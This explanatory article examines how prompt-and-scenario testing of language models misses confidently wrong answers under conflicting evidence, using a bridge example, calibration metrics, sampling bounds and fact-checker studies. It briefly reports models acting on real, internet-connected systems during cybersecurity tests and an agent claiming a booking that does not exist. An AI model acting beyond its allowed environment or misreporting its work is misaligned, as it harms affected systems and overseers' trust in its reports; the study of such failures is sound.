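# Why testing with prompts and scenarios can miss confidently wrong AI answers when the evidence conflicts

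## How models are tested with prompts and scenarios

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, using patterns learned from very large collections of writing. People use these models to answer questions, summarise documents and write software, and increasingly as agents that carry out a task over many steps by operating other programs. Developers test a model by writing a set of inputs, running the model on them and grading its outputs. The inputs may be plain questions or staged situations, such as a simulated help desk with an annoyed customer. Prompt-and-scenario testing covers both, and it produces many of the scores people use to compare models.

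This testing can miss an error that models make when their evidence conflicts, with some information supporting an answer and some contradicting it. The model states an answer as settled fact when it is false or nobody could yet be sure of it, and gives the reader no sign of the conflict. How a test can miss this error depends on what the test includes.

### The parts of a test

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) give an example of a test item in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, an anatomy question that asks which term describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. The item includes four possible answers (anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis) and an answer key, which marks homeostasis as correct. Liang and colleagues call a collection of such items for one use a scenario. The word can also mean, in a more everyday sense, a situation that testers stage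 for the model to act in.

The tester turns each item into a prompt, the exact text that the model receives. A prompt can include instructions, worked examples and supplied evidence, meaning the documents, search results or tool readings that the model should base its answer on. The anatomy item has no supplied evidence, so the model must rely on its training. The model's reply is called the output. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, compares the output with the answer key and passes or fails it.

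A test score describes how a model performs when prompted in one particular way, and small changes to the prompt can change the score greatly. Liang and colleagues tested the model OPT on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. It scored 79.1% when each answer option was presented in a separate prompt, but 30.2%, close to random guessing, when all the options appeared together in one prompt after five worked examples.

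Testing agents takes more setup. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a test in which a frustrated customer wants a refund. A second model often plays the customer in tests like this. The agent has tools for verifying the customer's identity, processing the refund and sending a confirmation. Code then checks that the ticket is marked as resolved and the refund as processed, while a language model uses a written rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy and based its answer on the refund policy it had looked up. The guide distinguishes the transcript, which is the full record of what the agent wrote and did, from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation.

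The tester combines these verdicts into a summary score. The simplest is accuracy, the share of items that passed. An agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so testers repeat the task and choose what to report. If an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is about 42% (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75), while the chance that at least one succeeds is above 98%. Anthropic recommends the stricter figure, the chance that all attempts succeed, for products whose users expect reliable behaviour every time.

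Large test suites condense results further. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023), the suite that Liang and colleagues built ranks models by average win rate (roughly, how often a model outscores other models) over 16 core scenarios and 65,000 examples. One bad answer among 65,000 has no visible effect on that average.

### From checklists to staged tasks

The older way to test language software was to measure its accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples kept out of training. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) argued in *Beyond Accuracy* that this often overestimates performance, because the held-out examples contain the same biases as the training examples. Their alternative, CheckList, borrows a method from software engineering in which the tester checks whether particular inputs produce the right outputs, without examining how the program works inside.

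CheckList has three types of test. A minimum functionality test is a batch of simple cases aimed at one skill, such as understanding negation. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the answer, such as adding a typo. A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should move the answer in a known direction. For example, if the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline, a program that rates sentiment should not rate the tweet as more positive. The typo changes only the wording, while the insult adds evidence, a difference that matters a good deal when evidence conflicts.

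The tests exposed frequent failures in products already on sale. When a negative phrase was added to a text, Google's sentiment service rated the text as more positive in 34.6% of cases. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the services of Microsoft, Google and Amazon all failed at least 90% of the time. A Microsoft team that had already tested its own product extensively found many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours. Those programs are long out of date, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts CheckList's small input changes to large language models. The commercial services did pass the simplest fairness checks, but Ribeiro and colleagues concluded only that they were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

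By 2022 the concern had shifted to how broadly models were tested. Language models could attempt almost any task involving text, but their developers reported results on different tests, so the models often couldn't be compared. Liang and colleagues reported that the average model had results on only 17.9% of the core scenarios in their suite, HELM. They raised the figure to 96.0% by running 30 models under the same conditions. They also measured seven aspects of performance, whereas most earlier suites had centred on accuracy. One was calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that no suite can cover every scenario, and they listed what theirs lacked.

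Anthropic's testing guide advises teams to begin with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. Each task should be worded so that two experts would independently reach the same verdict, and should have a reference solution that proves it can be solved. The guide also advises testing both when a behavior should occur and when it should not. For web search in Claude, Anthropic wrote queries where the model should search, such as one about the weather, and queries it should answer without searching, such as who founded Apple. A test set with only the first kind could have rewarded a model that searches for everything.

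A team can run thousands of test tasks before release without putting users at risk, and can rerun the same tasks after every change to see what broke. When a new model appears, a team with a good set of tests can evaluate it in days, while a team without one needs weeks. Writing the tasks also forces people to agree on what counts as success, since two engineers may read the same specification differently. The tasks can include conflicting evidence, and once someone has written one with a sound answer key, the test can expose confidently wrong answers with little effort and as often as needed. Anthropic still warns that automated tests can create false confidence when they do not match real use, and recommends also monitoring the live product, collecting user feedback and reading transcripts.

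### Kinds of conflicting evidence

*LegalWiz* (2025), a paper on legal documents, defines a contradiction as a pair of statements that cannot both be true under the same interpretation. Researchers sort conflicts by where the two statements appear.

A context-memory conflict is a clash between the supplied text and what the model learned in training. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey of the field, name two main causes. The first is that the world changes after training ends, so the model's stored facts are out of date while the supplied text is current. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025), a later survey, also singles out updated information. The second is that the supplied text is false, sometimes because somebody planted it. A model should follow the text in the first case and distrust it in the second, but the clash alone does not show which case applies.

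Testers usually have to create a conflict between a model's memory and the supplied text, because they cannot read the memory directly. In *Resolving Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) asked the model for fifty words on each of 9,083 subjects and treated the reply as what the model had stored. They then replaced a name, number or date in the reply, or the subject itself, with another from the same field, and gave the altered passage back to the model as supplied text. They also proposed that a model should recognise a conflict, locate it, and give the separate answers that the different sources support, leaving the choice to the user. A user in a hurry may prefer one answer to a list, but a single answer that doesn't mention the conflict meets no part of this standard.

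A conflict between documents occurs when texts supplied for the same question contradict each other. This happens easily in retrieval-augmented generation, where a system fetches documents from the web or a database and puts them into the prompt. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (Gokul, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) gives an example in which one document says the Detroit Shock won the 2003 women's basketball championship and another says they lost the final to the Los Angeles Sparks. Some conflicts appear only when three documents are read together. If one says the Smith family always holidays in the tropics in winter and another says they go skiing every winter, both can be true until a third says the family takes only one holiday a year.

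Cases like the Smiths' are hard for people too. Gokul and colleagues showed expert annotators 40 three-document conflicts, and the annotators spotted 17. A test writer can therefore include a conflict in an item without noticing, as well as leave one out.

Evidence can conflict for different reasons. *LegalWiz* mentions outdated statutes and overlapping jurisdictions. In *CONFLICTBANK*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a very large set of test items around misinformation, change over time, and words with more than one meaning, as when two people share a name and only one of them went to a given university. They first removed overlapping and contradictory entries from their source, the public database Wikidata, and then created conflicts by substitution. This gives the experimenter control, but it also keeps the disagreements already present in Wikidata out of the test.

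A single document can contradict itself. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) describes ContraDoc, a dataset of documents that each contain exactly one sentence causing a contradiction. One document includes both "Zully donated her kidney" and "Zully never donated her kidney." Other contradictions involve mismatched numbers, opinions or moods.

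Agents can also face a conflict between an instruction and what they observe while working. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) distinguishes an agent's task instructions, its action history and its current observations, such as file contents or tool output, any of which can conflict with the others. In an example from *AgentAbstain* (2026), a user tells the agent to forward the confirmation of Alice's 2 pm meeting, but the calendar shows the meeting at 3 pm. *AgentAbstain* treats abstention as the right response here, and also when two tools contradict each other and the request gives no way to decide between them. *KC-Bench* (2026) argues that existing interactive tests mostly measure task success and efficiency and overlook failures caused by conflicting knowledge. That claim helps justify the new test it introduces, and *AgentAbstain*, published two months earlier, had already included conflict items.

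A real case in which models' instructions conflicted with what they could observe appeared in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompt for a set of cybersecurity evaluations described a simulated environment with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner, the environment was connected to the internet, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* counts four such incidents.

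Researchers describe another category of conflict, intra-memory conflict, in which a model answers the same question differently when it is reworded because the model learned inconsistent facts in training. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) still lists it beside context-memory conflict and conflict between documents. Rewording the question can expose intra-memory conflict, but it is much less effective when the supplied evidence conflicts, because the evidence stays the same whatever the wording.

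### The bridge

In an invented example, a haulier asks an assistant whether a certain bridge is open to lorries. The assistant's search returns two travel pages that list the bridge as open and a notice from the highway authority that lists it as closed. Both travel pages copied the same data feed, so they amount to a single report. The assistant answers, "Yes, it is open."

The documents conflict, and the answer hides this from the haulier. It doesn't mention the notice or express any doubt, regardless of how uncertain the bridge's status is.

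Suppose the developer had a test suite on this subject. Its writers could have produced 400 bridge questions from templates in an afternoon, changing the bridge, the vehicle and the phrasing and adding a few typos. Each question might come with one official notice, or with several pages that agree, and the answer key would follow from them. An assistant could get all 400 right, which would usefully show that it can read a notice, tell a lorry from a car and cope with a misspelling. But the result would not show how it would handle the haulier's question, because no item in the suite sets an official notice against two copies of the same feed. To write that item, someone would have had to think of a question in which the sources disagree, the majority share an origin, and the official source is outnumbered.

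So a test suite can include hundreds of questions about bridges and still omit this one. Two separate questions are whether rewording the other 400 would have revealed the failure, and whether the grader would have marked "Yes, it is open" as a failure if the suite had included this question.

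## What counts as confidently wrong when evidence conflicts

A model is confidently wrong about a conflict when it has evidence on both sides and states one answer with more certainty than that evidence warrants, and the answer is false or the question is still open. In the first case, the model picks the wrong side, and the haulier drives to a closed bridge. In the second, the evidence doesn't settle whether the bridge is open, but the model says with certainty that it is. Even if the haulier gets across, the model was at fault, because it would have given the same answer from the same documents had the bridge been closed.

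Choosing one side of a conflict and failing to disclose the conflict are separate steps. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It mentioned the conflict in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. When one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, it answered only "1989". The internal signal for which document the model would follow was strongest while it was producing the answer. The signal for mentioning the conflict appeared in a later layer, before the response began. Larger models may disclose conflicts more often.

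Sometimes the prompt leaves no room for a model to say that the evidence conflicts. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) told models to answer with only a full name, then dropped that instruction in some settings. Without it, the models pointed out more contradictions but still didn't mention a large majority of them.

### Errors that look similar

In May 2024 a search engine's AI answers advised people to put glue in pizza sauce and to eat a rock a day. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article. Because the model had not invented either claim, a checker who asked only whether each claim had a source would have passed both answers. That check would have caught only a fabricated answer.

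A user can also lead a model into an error by insisting on it. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which persuasion made a model's confidence a worse guide to its accuracy, and in which the model's computed probability could rise as it switched to a wrong answer. The haulier did not pressure the model this way. A tester can tell the two failures apart by deleting the user's opinion from the conversation and checking whether the answer changes.

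Having too little evidence is also different from having conflicting evidence. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) labels a question "refuse" if the retrieved documents contain too little to answer it, and "conflict" if they support more than one answer. Another search may find missing evidence, but the haulier's assistant had already searched, and that search produced the conflict.

### How much confidence the documents warrant

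Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest to apply with odds. The calculation starts from the odds before anyone reads the documents, then multiplies them by how strongly each document favours one answer.

Suppose the haulier starts with even odds that the bridge is open. Each travel page is right 80% of the time, so it is four times as likely to list the bridge as open when the bridge is open as when it is closed. Its listing therefore favours "open" by 4 to 1. The highway authority is right 95% of the time, so its notice favours "closed" by 19 to 1. If the two pages gathered their information independently, together they favour "open" by 16 to 1 (4 × 4), and the odds of closed to open are 19 to 16. If both copied one feed, they count as one source, and the odds are 19 to 4.

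| The two travel pages | Odds of closed to open | Chance the bridge is closed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 19/16 | 54% |
| As likely copied as independent | 19/6 | 76% |
| Copied from one feed | 19/4 | 83% |

The middle row applies when the assistant cannot tell whether the pages share a source. The probability of two "open" listings is then 0.72 if the bridge is open (halfway between 0.64 and 0.80) and 0.12 if it is closed (halfway between 0.04 and 0.20), a ratio of 6 to 1.

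"Yes, it is open" is the less likely answer in all three rows. A flat "No, it is closed" would also be too confident in the top row, where the chance of closure is barely better than even. An independent third page listing the bridge as open would change the answer, because the odds of closure would fall to 19/64 and "open" would become 77% likely. If the third page were another copy, "closed" would stay at 83%. The haulier's question is worded the same way throughout, so the assistant cannot tell from the wording how sure to be.

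*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 news articles to a near-copy at another outlet. It also describes an experiment in which models read false claims about invented people. The model phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reprints from different outlets. A note that the three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference to phi4, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims once it had the note. No report contradicted another, so the experiment shows how models count agreeing sources, which is only part of settling a conflict. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that three AI agents that share a model family or a search tool may supply much less independent information than their three messages suggest.

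A model can also identify the more reliable source and still not follow it. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no effect on which source it followed. GPT-6 Sol switched sources every time the records were swapped. Both models scored 100% when a trusted record settled the question, so a test containing only such questions would have rated them equal.

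The result also depends on the even starting odds. If 19 out of 20 bridges on the haulier's routes are open on a given day, the starting odds are 19 to 1 for "open". With copied pages, the odds of closed to open become 19/4 × 1/19, or 1/4, and the chance that the bridge is closed drops from 83% to 20%.

### Measuring confidence over many answers

A single answer can't show whether a model was right to be 80% sure, so testers measure calibration over many answers. Models are often poorly calibrated. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that they routinely reported 90–100% confidence but were right far less often.

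Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures the mismatch. The tester groups answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 at 60% and gets 35 right. Its accuracy is 80% in the first group and 70% in the second, so both gaps are 10 points and the ECE is 0.10. The ECE does not show that the model was overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore also subtracts accuracy from average confidence. In this example both are 75%, so the difference is zero.

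Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right answers have confidences of 90% and 70%, and two wrong ones have 80% and 60%, the right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Subtracting 30 points from every confidence would change the calibration but not the AUROC. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports agents whose confidence helped rank their answers but was consistently higher than their success rate.

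A model can be well calibrated on average and still be badly overconfident when evidence conflicts. Suppose it answers 1,000 questions, all at 90% confidence, and 50 of them involve conflicting evidence. It gets 875 of the 950 ordinary questions right and 25 of the 50 conflicts. Its overall accuracy is therefore 90%, which matches its confidence and gives an ECE of zero, even though it is right on only 50% of the conflicts. Its AUROC would be 0.5 because its confidence never varies. A tester could conclude from that score that the confidence was uninformative, but not that conflicts were the problem.

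*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (Nazzal, 2026) reports overconfidence when evidence conflicted, though in very few cases. The model gpt-4.1-nano read 45 invented case descriptions, each in three prompt versions, and chose between Alzheimer-type decline and impairment caused by depression. On the 108 trials that had a right answer, it scored 93.5% with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident overall. But five of its seven errors came from nine trials, based on only three case descriptions, in which moderate signs of Alzheimer-type decline competed with signs of depression. On those trials it was right 44.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 72.8%. Missing information lowered its confidence by about five points, while conflicting information had no detectable effect. The model made no errors in the other groups with conflicting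 signs, and the newer GPT-5.5 made none anywhere in the test.

### What a model should do with a conflict

Some methods make the model follow the text it receives, which may be its only source on last night's road closure or a company's internal rules. The glue recipe shows how this can go wrong. Relying on what the model learned in training instead protects it from jokes and planted pages, but also makes it ignore a correct new document. Neither rule helps the haulier much, because the conflict is between documents and the model probably learned nothing about this bridge in training.

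Others want the model to tell the user about the conflict. Wang and colleagues' standard is that a model should give the separate answers its sources support. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that contradictions among retrieved passages barely changed the confidence of earlier question-answering systems, and proposed that a model should abstain from giving a single answer when the passages support several. *ConflictScore* (2026) tries a milder approach, prompting the model for hedged reports that acknowledge different viewpoints.

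The answer "the authority lists it as closed, two travel pages list it as open" is short and honest, but it can mislead the haulier because two sources against one seems to favour "open". If both pages copied the same feed, the evidence favours "closed" by nearly five to one, which a bare list of answers doesn't show. People who see a warning on every answer may also stop reading the warnings.

Pham and Tran argue for weighing the sources, starting from an estimate of how often the supplied text is right. They test this with GRACE, a set of questions built from Wikidata. Each question comes with four versions of the supplied facts: one intact, one missing the fact that gives the answer, one with a false fact in its place, and one with both the true and false facts. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer scores zero. The question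 and the model's own knowledge stay the same across versions, so any change in the score comes from the supplied facts.

Any rule fixed in advance has a weakness that simple algebra exposes. If π is the share of supplied texts that are right, the rule's expected score is

score(π) = π × (score on right texts) + (1 − π) × (score on wrong texts),

which is a straight line. A plain reader, meaning the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answering in a single step, scored 70.5 on intact facts and −63.9 on false ones. By the formula it would score about 57 if 90% of texts were right and about −30 if only 25% were. GenRead, a method that ignores the supplied text, stays close to zero whatever π is. The better method therefore depends on π, and a system that knows π can do at least as well as any fixed rule at every value. None of the thirteen methods that Pham and Tran ran was strong on both intact and false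 facts.

The size of the disagreement between the model and the supplied text cannot replace π, because it does not show which of them is wrong. AdaCAD, an existing method, gives the text more weight the more the text changes the model's predictions. With false facts supplied, that weight averaged 0.345 on questions that the model Llama-3.1-8B could answer correctly unaided and 0.343 on questions it got wrong unaided. On the 267 questions the model could answer unaided, AdaCAD gave a wrong answer 69.7% of the time. The plain reader's rate was lower, at 19.9%, mostly because it declined to answer instead.

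In Pham and Tran's system, the model first writes down what it knows in six separate runs, and a small trained program estimates how reliable each note is. The model then reports separately what the supplied text supports and what it remembers. A second program adjusts the candidate answers for π and commits to one only if its probability is above 50%, the break-even point when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

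With π set to its true value of 0.25, the system scored 45.3 using Qwen and 35.0 using Llama, while the best rival scores were 29.4 and 27.5. The system's warnings matter more for the haulier than these scores. When the supplied fact was false, the plain Qwen reader gave a wrong answer without mentioning a conflict in 69.2% of cases. The new system cut this to 11.1%, but it also flagged a conflict in 12.7% of cases where the facts were intact. When true and false facts appeared together, which is closest to the haulier's situation, it flagged a conflict in only 38.8% of cases.

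Those figures come from the data Pham and Tran used to develop the system, and it did worse elsewhere. On ClashEval, an outside test in which 89% of the documents contained altered facts, the Llama version scored −29.1, better than most methods but worse than GenRead's −9.5. The part meant to prevent overconfidence was itself overconfident, giving an average probability of 49% to answers that were right 18% of the time. On housing-law questions, where Qwen's own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time, the system scored 2.0 and the plain reader 11.4. Repetition could also mislead the system, as when all six runs named the same wrong doctoral adviser for the biologist Richard Dawkins.

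The case against fixed rules does not depend on how well this system works. But it assumes that deployments differ only in how often the supplied text is right, and someone still has to estimate that frequency. The haulier's assistant would also need information about which pages had copied each other, which π does not provide.

### Hard cases for the definition

Suppose five independent travel pages list the bridge as open, a sixth lists it as closed, and the sixth is right. If each page's report is 4 to 1 evidence for what it says, then starting from even odds, the combined odds are 256 to 1 that the bridge is open. An assistant that replies "almost certainly open, though one page disagrees" is wrong but not confidently wrong, because its certainty matched its evidence. If the five pages had copied one feed, the odds would be even and the same reply would be far too confident. Models differ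 greatly in how they treat such cases. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, changing whether reports had independent origins shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 percentage points and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7.

Two documents may seem to conflict when one has simply replaced the other. If the authority announced a closure in March and a reopening in June, both notices were correct when they appeared, and a plain "open" is warranted in July. An assistant that only reported that the notices disagree would withhold a good answer. If the notices had no dates, a plain "open" would no longer be warranted. The same problem arises when the outdated source is the model's memory. On questions about company owners, chief executives and other office-holders, Pham and Tran's system scored 16.1 points lower than the plain reader when the supplied facts were intact, because it sometimes answered from the model's memory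 instead.

On a question of opinion, such as whether the bridge spoils the view, two reviewers can disagree without either having a fact wrong. Calibration can't be measured here because there is no true answer, and evidence about the reviewers' reliability wouldn't provide one. A model can still overclaim by presenting one reviewer's taste as fact or as the general view. It can avoid this by reporting both views, as in "One reviewer calls it an eyesore, another admires it", or by labeling an opinion as an opinion.

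## Which cases a test set leaves out

The developer whose assistant got a perfect score on 400 bridge questions still doesn't know how it would answer the haulier. A test set is a sample of the cases a model could meet, and passing it supports a claim only about cases like those in the sample. That much is ordinary statistics. Conflicts are also scarce in many samples, partly because test writers remove them, though there is less evidence for this claim. A high score can therefore be very weak evidence of how a model handles conflicts.

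### What a pass can support

Software engineers worked on this problem long before language models existed. In a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that software doesn't wear out as a bearing does. A program gives either a right or a wrong output for each input, and its failures look random because the inputs arrive unpredictably. (A language model adds some randomness, since it can answer the same prompt differently on two runs.) A program's failure rate therefore depends on the stream of inputs it receives.

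Littlewood and Strigini (1993) warn in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that test results can predict reliability in use only if the test cases are statistically representative of the inputs in use. They note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody at the time could calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. An assistant that reads one official notice and an assistant that searches the open web are in different environments in this sense, even if hauliers ask both the same questions.

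### The arithmetic of a clean run

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently and at random. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli use the same expression in the form 1 − (1 − p)^n, the probability of at least one failure. To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, the tester sets the probability of a clean run to 5% and solves for p:

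(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The result is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which means that if the true rate were higher, all n cases would pass less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability would depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

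| Cases tested, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that passes all 1,000 tests has an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate, but only for questions mixed in the same proportions as the test. If 20 of the 1,000 questions contained conflicting evidence, the bound for such questions is 14%. For the developer whose 400 bridge questions included no conflicting evidence, that bound is 100%.

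The overall score does not help much either. A model that failed all 20 conflicts and passed everything else would score 98%, the same as a model that passed all 20 and failed 20 ordinary questions. From a score of 99%, the tester could conclude that the model passed at least half of the conflicts, since it failed only ten items in all. If the model that failed every conflict were then used in a service where a quarter of the questions involve one, it would be right 75% of the time instead of 98%.

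Averages can hide other weak spots too. The Open Data Institute tested models on questions about British public services and reported "extremely high variance" and a long tail in every model, though its test wasn't about conflicting evidence.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, which questions built from the same template are not. If a model misreads one notice, it will probably misread the same notice with another bridge's name in it. A thousand items built from 20 templates may provide little more information than 20 independent observations, which would put the bound closer to 14% than to 0.3%. And when a tester picks items by hand to look for bugs, the bound has no strict meaning, because the items are not a random sample.

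### How conflicts drop out of the sample

Test writers have good reasons to avoid disputed questions. Anthropic advises that two experts should reach the same verdict on every task, which excludes questions graders would disagree about, often because sources conflict. Su and colleagues deleted contradictory entries from Wikidata before creating their own conflicts.

Research on naturally occurring conflicts also filters its questions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, collected questions whose search results disagree, but accepted only those with a single definitive answer. They excluded matters of opinion, questions with several right answers and questions nobody could answer. Before running their experiments, they also removed questions for which the annotator had found no correct answer in the search results. A model that always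 picks one answer is therefore marked down only when it picks the wrong one. These examples show that some test builders filter questions and why they do it, but not how common the practice is.

However, filtering out ambiguous questions does not remove conflicts from the evidence. Liu and colleagues took questions that earlier researchers had labelled unambiguous, submitted each to Google and collected up to ten results. An annotator read the results one at a time and found that they led to more than one answer for about 25% of the 1,510 questions. "When did Kendrick Lamar's first album come out?" produced a date in 2011, another in 2003 and a third at the end of the 2010s. Questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results almost 40% of the time, and those beginning with "who" about 20%. A model could not always go with the majority, because only 29% of the questions with conflicting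 results had an answer that at least half of the results supported.

The 25% is a rough figure. Each question had only one annotator, and when one of the researchers rechecked 50 questions, agreement with the original annotations on whether there was a conflict had a kappa of 0.615 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The annotators judged short extracts, and the full pages might have explained some of the differences between answers. *ConflictScore* cites the study as finding "contradictory evidence" for 25% of questions, but Liu and colleagues counted any two different answers as a conflict, including some that could both be true. Even if half of these cases were false alarms, one question in eight would still involve a conflict, far more than the 20 in 1,000 in the example above.

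Whether a test includes conflicts depends largely on how it supplies the evidence. A question with no documents, or with one checked passage, cannot involve a conflict between documents, but the same question with live search results may well involve one. A tester who drew 1,000 questions of this kind and kept whatever the search engine returned could expect about 250 conflicts. The coverage argument would then be weak for conflicts in general, although it would still apply to particular kinds of conflict.

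### How conflicts multiply

Evidence can conflict in a great many ways. Suppose an assistant reads three web pages about one bridge in a fixed order. Each page lists the bridge as open or closed, which makes eight patterns, six of them with a disagreement. Each page may be reliable or unreliable, which gives eight combinations. The pages may have been published in any of six orders. They may also share origins in five ways: all independent, all copied from one feed, or any one of the three pairs copied from one feed with the remaining page independent. Multiplying 6 × 8 × 6 × 5 gives 1,440 different conflicts for one question. Some would hardly ever occur, since copies of one feed rarely disagree unless one is out of date. With ten pages, the number Liu and colleagues requested from Google, the same calculation gives about 440 quadrillion.

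If a model weighs evidence by a sound general rule, a few well-chosen cases can represent the rest, just as nobody needs to test a calculator on every sum. But passing the easy cases doesn't prove that a model has such a rule. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, two models had perfect scores on easy cases but treated harder ones differently from each other. A tester can't know in advance which of the 1,440 differences a given model ignores, or which irrelevant differences, such as the reading order, affect its answer.

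A large random sample can also miss rare kinds of conflict. If two copied pages contradict a single official notice in one question out of 10,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 90% chance of including no such case. A service that answers a million questions would receive about 100.

### Evidence changes while the test stays the same

The documents and answer key in a saved test item stay the same, but the evidence online for the same question can change from week to week as new pages appear alongside old ones.

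The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has tested chatbots during this period of change. From February 2026, its reporters put a neutrally worded question about each claim to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before publishing an article on it, and asked again afterwards. They recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all said that an AI-generated picture of a Ryanair cabin window was real, and all three corrected themselves once the article was online. When asked about a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission, Grok and one Gemini model used the fact check to give the right answer, but two other Gemini models still got it wrong. When asked about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok dropped an invented quotation after the article appeared but then denied that he was the mayor.

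Full Fact's account does not give the total number of questions, so the 39 errors do not give a failure rate. OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used its programming interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and that supplying links to social media posts instead of the images themselves affected the results. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said the claims were "consistently debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. The retest is weak evidence about breaking news, because Google ran it after Full Fact had contacted the company, when fact checks were already available.

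Only some of these errors were failures to handle conflicting evidence. Before the article appeared, a chatbot may have found only the false posts. If so, it had too little evidence and should have expressed doubt. After the article appeared, the web held both it and the posts, and the chatbots that were still wrong were much more like the haulier's assistant.

Someone has to know the right answer before a test can have an answer key, and by the time most people know it, the evidence that settles the question is usually public. A developer who built a test from published fact checks and let the model search the web would therefore be testing it in the easier period, when it could find that evidence. In the trial, Full Fact could grade answers from the harder period because its reporters had done the research but not yet published it.

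In a second project, Full Fact asked chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks instead of waiting for new claims. The first report from this benchmark, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate and reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive civic questions. But some answers presented outdated information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere.

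*Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, gives examples from a test of five chatbots. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several models gave the right year for England's last major football trophy, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. Gemini and Claude quoted a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. A page with the old rate was correct when it was published, so an assistant that finds it alongside a newer page faces a conflict that nobody created on purpose. The assistant may instead have found neither page and relied on its training, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which happened.

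If a developer had written the prime minister question in June and never updated the answer key, DeepSeek's September answer would have passed. Answer keys do go out of date. *ConflictScore* describes a tool for detecting conflicts. Its developers inspected 50 cases where it disagreed with the reference labels, and found the labels wrong in 28, in some cases because the answer had changed.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear

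Testers can sometimes estimate how often a failure will occur before they have seen it happen. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test might still get a dangerous one in 1% of attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this fraction the elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers or, with less computation, from the probabilities the model computes for a particular harmful text.

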